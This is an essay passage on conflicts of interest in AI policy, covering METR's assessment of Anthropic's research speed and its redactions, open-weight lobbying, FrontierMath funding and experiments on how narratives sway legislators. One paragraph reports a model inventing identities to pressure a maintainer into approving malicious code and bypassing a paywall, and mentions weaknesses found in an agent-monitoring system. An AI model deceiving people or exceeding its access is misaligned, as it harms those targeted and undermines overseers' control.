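Anthropic's draft federal law fits the charge of understatement better. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Model evaluators would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise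 enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The requirement to show an imminent risk is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings. If AI can improve as quickly as the company says, a danger may become imminent only weeks before it causes harm, and a court case could easily take longer. Anthropic may have weakened the draft because it thought a stronger one would never pass. That would be a respectable reason, but a company that wanted light regulation could have written the same text. The advocates who objected also had an interest, since their organisations exist to campaign for strict rules.

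### What Anthropic wrote in private

METR was able to compare a private Anthropic document with the public version. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research so much that people could no longer oversee it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised the reassuring part of the report, that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

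Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

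The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could not have known whether Anthropic meant 1.97 or 1.2. The difference matters because two is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and automated research is a plausible cause.

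METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic might have crossed this threshold by the time of the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. In May, METR (2026) had also accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's previous report, but wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it, partly because the evidence relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions.

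Anthropic's private assessment was therefore slightly more worried than its public one, which is consistent with the charge of understatement. But the gap was small, and the August report contained plenty of bad news. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected little from these reports but found that this one revealed alarming facts that Anthropic "did not have to disclose". He added the condition that the company must not have silently left out the worst.

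Anthropic's later statements were closer to METR's view. Early in November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and on 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed in current ones. METR's report may have hastened the announcement, though Anthropic had the underlying data all along.

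### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They relied partly on an index that combines many test scores into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 to allow for errors in the scores.

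Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or the company may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. The scores also come from tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how far the gains extend to messier work. AP (2026) left that qualification out of its opening summary, which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

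METR had better evidence than the index, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

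His reason is plausible, because helping every laboratory go faster would be dangerous if Anthropic is right about the risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets. Since the company had both safety and commercial reasons to redact, we can infer little about its motives from the decision.

Anthropic's decision to drop a check by METR partway through looks worse. The company had agreed to let METR examine how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, and METR had not yet reached any conclusion. Companies keep such figures secret for commercial reasons, so Anthropic may have had nothing embarrassing to hide. But the figure would have been one of the best tests of whether the company acts on its warnings.

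Anthropic's public warnings do not seem to have been exaggerated, at least about the pace of research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that people inside the AI companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" about what they could see, and that outsiders should have believed them. Mowshowitz has himself warned of catastrophe for years, so this conclusion suits his views. Still, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher now at METR who had no AI company salary, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That forecast was probably too low, and executives with billions at stake were more accurate.

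### The letter against restricting open-weight models

Companies that warn against regulation have interests too. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. He reads the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from banning or limiting these models on safety grounds.

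The signatories argued that closed models, which only their owners can inspect, may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them would create "single points of failure". Open-weight models let many researchers look for faults and develop safeguards. This is a serious argument, and it applies to the alignment researchers who now need a company's permission to do their work. But criminals can also study an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot take it back.

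Most of the signatories would profit if governments took their advice. Freely available models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and for Microsoft's and Amazon's computers. Start-ups save money when they can download a model instead of paying for each use. But a signatory's position does not always match its investments. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, which did not sign, and Microsoft part-owns OpenAI, whose best models are closed.

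Anthropic published its own position three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better AI than America's. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open-weight models, but he wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". The letter had defended distillation, which means training one model on another's output, as a normal technique.

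Both sides took the position on distillation that suited their business. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and loses customers if a rival can copy those models' abilities cheaply. Many of the signatories gain from cheap models. If Sacks's suspicion of frightening claims is fair when applied to Anthropic, it is also fair when applied to companies that warn of disaster if only a few people or companies control AI. Suspicion of either side doesn't settle whether distillation is theft or whether an open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon.

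On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Slower progress could reduce the value of their shares, which counts in favour of their sincerity. However, they asked for tools and not an immediate slowdown, so signing didn't require them to give anything up at the time. Three months later METR found Anthropic's research moving at about twice its old speed, though a company can honestly want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone.

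### What METR's terms allow

A company can influence an evaluator by means other than payment. Under the terms of several METR publications in 2026, Anthropic could change the text. The table compares a September summary of tests (METR, 2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and the November assessment.

| Publication | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
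|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Test scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it | METR approved the edited version |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact anything not already public | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

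The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was published without redactions, while the November assessment had most of its best evidence redacted. The most likely reason is that METR saw far more in November, so there was more to remove. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR gave readers a better measure by stating whether any redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

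Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get roughly the access that employees have. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the arrangement, explains that Anthropic gave up its veto. The company can require redactions only in categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it finds the redactions justified. One category is information about how Anthropic designs its models, which could still cover a lot of what METR wants to publish.

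Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. It named Accenture as another of its evaluators. Even without shares, a consultancy that sells advice on AI has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier.

METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators chosen by someone else would largely remove this pressure. Until then, METR's best protection is that several companies want its approval and would value it less if METR never criticised anyone.

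### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI was criticised for its late disclosure that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems, when no other model had managed 2 per cent. Epoch added a note about the funding to its paper at about the same time, but few people noticed until January 2025, when critics raised it on the forum LessWrong.

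Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. The contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

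After the disclosure, people asked whether OpenAI had trained on the answers, and nobody outside the company could be sure. Epoch had withheld some problems from OpenAI so that it could test for this. Epoch also ran its own tests and found in April 2025 that the public version of o3 solved about 10 per cent of the problems. This does not prove cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different model with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But readers who had used the original figure to judge the public version would have expected too much from it.

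Epoch now tells readers which problems OpenAI owns and can see. This is more useful than disclosing only the funding, because it shows readers which results deserve suspicion. OpenAI has also turned out to be right in its broader claim that AI was getting much better at mathematics very quickly. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the revised version of the benchmark's hardest section.

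### Employees who speak out

A company's researchers are often the first to know about a danger and have the most to lose by revealing it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the condition and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

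If people who leave a company have signed away the right to speak, their silence doesn't show that they had nothing to complain about. The agreements at OpenAI also forbade people to mention that the agreements existed.

California's SB 53 now protects some employees who tell the state's attorney general, the federal government or certain managers about a catastrophic danger. It mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It may not protect an engineer in another department who notices a problem, or a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper. Lawmakers could extend the protection to all staff and contractors without exposing many trade secrets, since most reports would still go to officials.

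### Results that hurt the sponsor

Publishing embarrassing results is one of the better ways for a company's researchers to earn trust, but readers have to ask whom a result embarrasses. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during a British government test to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. That report is bad publicity, but it also makes the model sound formidable. Anthropic also confirmed that Claude had got round a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia during a routine internal project, which is harder to mistake for advertising.

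Outsiders can publish things that a company's staff might not. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR says it has not verified this. Without that disclosure, readers might trust OpenAI's claim because of METR's reputation.

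Stating uncertainty also helps, particularly when researchers explain where it comes from. METR said that a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it, and that its team was not unanimous. Cotra, who works at METR, drew a much more dramatic conclusion from the same report, but she said that this was her own opinion and that she had not seen the redacted evidence. She also explained her reasoning in enough detail for readers to change it.

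Cotra argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Computing power for training is growing no faster than before, so all of the acceleration has to come from better methods. She estimated that researchers must be discovering these two to three times as fast. Discoveries need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raised this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find.

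The answer depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to computing power. If they matter equally, as assumed, labour must speed up about sixfold (2.5<sup>2</sup> = 6.25) to increase discoveries 2.5-fold. If labour matters twice as much, a speed-up of about fourfold is enough (2.5<sup>1.5</sup> = 3.95). In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which seems to support Cotra, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

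### How much to believe an interested speaker

A warning from someone who profits from giving it is weaker evidence than one from someone who does not, but it is still evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being seriously dangerous. Suppose also that the company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because warnings bring publicity. After a warning, the reader should raise the estimate only to about 27 per cent.

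Now suppose an independent evaluator would confirm the danger 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. If the evaluator does confirm it, the estimate should rise from 27 to 75 per cent. The evaluator's opinion counts for much more than the company's because the evaluator would seldom give a false alarm. It counts for less if the evaluator has seen only what the company chose to show it, since both opinions may then rest on the same mistake.

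Readers can give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. Anthropic's admission that it had crossed its own threshold deserves more weight than its general warnings, because the admission could bring new obligations and scrutiny from regulators. Similarly, a chip company that called for limits on open-weight models would deserve more attention than one that opposed them.

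Governments can check claims that ordinary readers cannot. Mowshowitz endorses Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the evidence that METR saw but could not publish. They could read it in confidence, much as bank regulators examine accounts they never release. Rival laboratories would learn nothing, so Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions would not justify refusing.

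## Experiments on whether narratives move policymakers

A publication about AI can change the law only if policymakers notice it, believe it and act on it, and if enough of their colleagues do the same. Reporters traced some of the Tony Blair Institute's proposals into government plans, but this cannot show what ministers would have done without the institute. Experiments can estimate a message's effect, because researchers choose at random who receives it and compare those people with people who did not. Most of the relevant experiments have tested whether people notice or believe a message, and few have measured its effect on votes.

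### Emails to state legislators

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether stories about AI get legislators' attention. In late 2021 the two political scientists, who run an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices.

Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Two contained a narrative, or story, about what AI is doing to society, two offered expert information in fact sheets, and two only described the think tank. Within each pair, one email emphasised economic and technological competition and the other emphasised ethics. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, according to an article by Schiff and Schiff for the London School of Economics. The other was about Robert Williams, whom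 police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the linked material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Engagement was 34 per cent higher with a narrative than with the plain description of the think tank, and 28 per cent higher with expert information. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, 134 would have responded to the narrative and 128 to the expert information. The researchers concluded that narratives work as well as expertise, even on a subject as technical as AI.

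Comparing stories with fact sheets is more informative than comparing either with the plain email, which linked to the think tank's website. Most people would rather open a story or a fact sheet than an organisation's home page, so some of the 34 per cent may reflect the home page's lack of appeal.

Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethics as in competition. Offices engaged more in well-staffed, full-time legislatures and in states with no AI laws yet. An author with something to gain would therefore find the most receptive audience in a well-staffed legislature that had not yet passed AI laws, though such a legislature also has more staff who could check the author's claims.

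Clicking a link is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. An aide may have opened the link without telling the legislator, and a legislator who disliked the message may have opened it to prepare a reply. Registering for a free webinar doesn't commit anyone to anything either. The experiment shows that a story can get a few minutes of an office's time, which lobbyists value highly, but it did not measure what legislators thought afterwards.

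The experiment did not test conflicts of interest either. All the emails came from the same think tank, so the results do not show whether legislators would have been warier of the same story from an AI company, or from a think tank that named its donors. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT was released. Legislators now hear about AI constantly from well-funded groups on several sides, so one more email may interest them less.

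### What Congress took up from the public

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, investigated whether members of Congress follow the public in choosing which aspects of AI to talk about. He collected about 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 articles from *The New York Times*. He searched them for keywords associated with innovation, international competition or ethics.

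He used statistical models to test whether members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did. When public messages rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), Congress posted about 1.5 more messages a week than its average of 6.7, an increase of 22 per cent. The increase was 20 per cent for messages about innovation, 13 per cent for ethics and 4 per cent for competition, though chance could explain the last two. Congress had very little influence on the public.

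Schiff concluded that the public influences Congress on AI in general and on AI's economic benefits, but has no special influence on ethics. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because Congress posted only about two messages a week on the ethics of AI and a real effect could easily have been missed. Schiff accepts that the public may have had some influence there. His figures also cannot prove that the public caused any of the increases in Congress's posts, since a dramatic news story could have prompted both voters and politicians to post in the same week. A second model, which tested whether public messages came first, gave similar results but could not rule out every such cause.

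"The public" here means people who used a hashtag. They were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most voters, and some must have worked in the industry, so the influence Schiff detected may have come partly from people with a stake in the technology.

The share of Congress's messages about AI that concerned ethics rose from almost none to around half over the three years. Among the public, it rose only from about 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Members of Congress must have got most of their interest in ethics from sources other than the public, perhaps from academics, campaigners or newspapers. The share of *New York Times* articles on AI that touched on ethics rose from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent in the same period.

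More talk about ethics did not necessarily produce stronger policy. In his doctoral dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) found that American policy discussions gave ethics a lot of attention but often treated it superficially, as secondary to economic growth and rivalry with other countries. He also found that experts, not the public, still dominated the choice of solutions. Experts with ties to industry therefore have more opportunity to influence policy than a count of politicians' messages would suggest.

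### Whether op-eds change minds

The best evidence that a published article can change people's beliefs comes from research on op-eds. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited 3,571 Americans through a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Some read one of five real op-eds, with the newspaper's logo and the author's name and affiliation, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on all five subjects, and the researchers surveyed them again after ten and thirty days.

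In a second experiment, the researchers emailed more than 32,000 journalists, legislative staff, think tank scholars, lobbyists, financiers and other professionals, and 2,181 took part. Participants read either one of four op-eds from the first experiment or nothing, and answered a follow-up survey ten days later.

All five op-eds argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax or replacing government healthcare for veterans with vouchers, and none was about AI. The table shows how far each op-ed moved its readers towards the author's view on a seven-point scale, compared with people who had read nothing.

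| Subject of the op-ed | General public | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Funding Amtrak, the national railway | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Political attacks on climate sceptics | 0.43 | Not tested |
| A flat tax | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Healthcare for veterans | 0.77 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| The benefits of Wall Street | 0.92 | 0.79 |

These are large effects for an article that took most people two to four minutes to read. The average effect across several questions on each topic was 0.52 standard deviations for the public and 0.28 for the professionals, according to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects some of the paper's figures. Effects of this size would move a member of the public from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 70th, and a professional to about the 61st. Both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the libertarian view, though Democrats moved somewhat less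 on average.

About half of the effect had disappeared after ten days. Among the public, who answered a third survey, most of the rest was still there after a month. The researchers suggest that an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind, which soon fade, and gives readers new information, which lasts. If so, an author with a conflict of interest could have a lasting influence whether well informed or not, since readers may remember misleading information just as well as accurate information.

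The researchers also estimated the cost of changing one reader's mind by dividing the cost of an op-ed by the number of readers it persuades. They assumed that a typical article in a national publication has about 400,000 readers. A ghost-writer who also places the article charges between $5,000 and $25,000. At $5,000, with 20 per cent of readers persuaded, each changed mind costs about 6 cents. If the op-ed costs $50,000, reaches only 200,000 people and persuades 10 per cent of them, each costs $2.50. The researchers considered 50 cents to $3 a reasonable range. If half of the effect fades within ten days, a lasting change costs roughly twice as much.

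An AI company could easily afford either price, but Coppock and colleagues calculated that even a very successful op-ed would shift national opinion by only about 0.02 percentage points, because so few people read it. An op-ed on data centres matters more if one of its readers chairs the committee about to vote on them. The researchers regard their experimental results as an upper limit because ordinary readers, unlike the participants, can skip an article or read a reply to it.

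The study itself had a conflict of interest. Ekins and Kirby worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington that paid the respondents' fees and whose scholars had written four of the five op-eds in the experiment. Cato scholars published 944 op-eds in 2015, so the institute benefits from evidence that op-eds work. The paper disclosed these ties, and the author note under a newspaper article by Coppock and colleagues also named Cato.

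The study had good safeguards. Cato agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found, the researchers registered most of their analysis before starting, and other people can check their data. But they had not registered their measure of how many people changed their minds. This measure depends on how favourable an answer must be to count as agreement with an op-ed's author, and the researchers presented three thresholds. Under the one they used for their main estimate, the op-eds persuaded 20 per cent of the public and 12 per cent of professionals. The strictest threshold gave almost the same figures, but the most lenient gave 13 and 6 per cent. The estimated cost per person persuaded depends on this choice, so it is the least reliable figure in the study. It is also the figure a think tank would most like to show its donors. The main finding, that op-eds persuade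 people who read them, does not depend on it.

### Fear of catastrophe and concern about present harms

Critics of AI companies often argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, a company could escape scrutiny of its current products by warning of a distant catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

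Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

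Headlines about catastrophe increased people's belief that AI could cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on concern about present harms was less consistent. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause such harms. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

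The evidence therefore suggests that frightening headlines do not make individuals stop caring about bias or misinformation. It does not settle whether they distract institutions. A survey respondent can rate both the danger in the headline and these other harms highly, but a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose between them, and a foundation cannot spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes a similar point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The Umeå University researchers' complaint about the UN panel also concerned which risks an institution had put first.

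Some campaigners doubt that stories of extinction are good at getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public concern rises more when messages deal with lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and wanted to find out how to mobilise the public. This aim gives them a good reason to be accurate about which messages work, since a campaign based on the wrong answer would fail, but no similar reason to choose the risks that matter most.

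### From belief to votes and laws

Experiments on other subjects suggest that stories affect legislators' attention more predictably than their opinions. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narratives can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies, the opposite of what advocates want. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) studied support for policies to help places with few shops selling healthy food. A national map of the problem seemed to matter only when it accompanied a story about an individual. Schiff and Schiff sent stories and fact sheets in separate emails, so their experiment could not detect an effect of combining them.

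Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, came closer to measuring votes. He worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each on four of the bills, picked at random. He could then compare support for a bill in about 300 cases where he had briefed the legislator and about 900 where he had not. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, presented his work as part of an optimistic account of lawmakers. But Zelizer gave legislators policy research, not stories, and did so on behalf of fellow legislators, whom they had more reason to trust than a company.

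Experiments cannot easily test whether narratives change legislation, because researchers cannot randomly assign which laws pass. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) instead used case studies of AI regulation in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They also surveyed 129 state legislators, about 2 per cent of those they invited.

Researchers found that both parties often supported early AI laws, partly because neither had yet made the issue its own. Advocates also used what the researchers call "subsystem shopping", attaching a proposal to whichever policy area had the easiest politics. A rule about algorithms may pass quietly as insurance regulation but cause a fight as a policing measure. As lobbying became better organised and proposals became stricter, the parties found it harder to agree.

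Legislators often deferred to academics and other experts they saw as non-partisan. Undisclosed ties between universities and technology companies therefore matter more, because a professor may persuade people who would discount the same advice from a lobbyist. However, all four case studies concern measures that passed. State legislatures considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, and the researchers initially identified 19 that became law. Respected academics may have supported many of the bills that failed.

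The table shows how far researchers have tested each link between a publication and a law.

| Link | Best evidence | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication to attention | Schiff and Schiff's random emails | State legislative offices | AI |
| Attention to belief | Coppock and colleagues' op-eds | The public and policy professionals | Taxes, transport and other policies |
| Attention to belief | Hoes and Gilardi's headlines | The public | AI |
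| Belief to support for a bill | Zelizer's random briefings | State legislators | 16 pending bills |
| Votes to law | Jacobson and colleagues' case studies, with no experiment | Legislators and lobbyists in three states | AI |

An effect can shrink a great deal across these links. Suppose that out of 1,000 offices, 100 engage with a plain email and 134 with a story. Suppose also that the material persuades 12 per cent of those who engage with it, the figure for professionals who read op-eds. The plain email then persuades 12 legislators and the story 16. The four extra supporters might get a law passed if they sat on the same committee, but not if they were scattered across the country.

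The links also do not always come in this order. A legislator may vote with the party without any particular belief about AI, and look for a supportive report afterwards. The report would then appear in the debate and the footnotes without having changed the vote.

### Speakers who disclose an interest

None of these experiments varied whether a message about AI came with a disclosed conflict of interest. Coppock and colleagues came closest, because their readers could see each author's affiliation. Articles that named the Cato Institute persuaded many readers, so an affiliation does not cancel an op-ed's effect. But every copy carried the affiliation, so there was no comparison with readers who didn't see it. Readers who had never heard of Cato would also have learned little from its name.

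The experiments on disclosure in medicine and economics compare messages with and without a conflict of interest, but they tested doctors, economists and the public. Politicians may react differently. They are used to hearing from people who want something, so they may discount advice from people with a stake more than a doctor would. But they may also listen more closely to a large employer in their district because it has a stake.

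Repeating the email experiment would be a fairly cheap way to test whether disclosing a conflict of interest changes how legislators respond. All the legislators would get the same story about AI, but half of the emails would add a sentence saying that an AI company had paid for the research. If the disclosure reduced engagement from 10 to 8 per cent of offices, an experiment with 7,300 offices would detect the difference about 85 times in 100. The researchers would need a real report with real funding, since deceiving legislators would be wrong and could make them less willing to take part in research. A second version could disclose money from a donor who wants AI companies restrained, to test whether legislators are equally suspicious of both sides.

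Clicks would be a poor measure in this experiment, because a legislator might open a company's report out of suspicion. Asking legislators afterwards whether they agreed with the report would be better, and recording who supported a pending bill, as Zelizer did, would be better still. The experiment still would not measure how disclosure changes what people write, because it would hold the text of the message constant. In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure did harm by encouraging advisers to exaggerate. Researchers would therefore also have to let companies and campaigners write their own messages, with and without the duty to disclose, and compare what they wrote.
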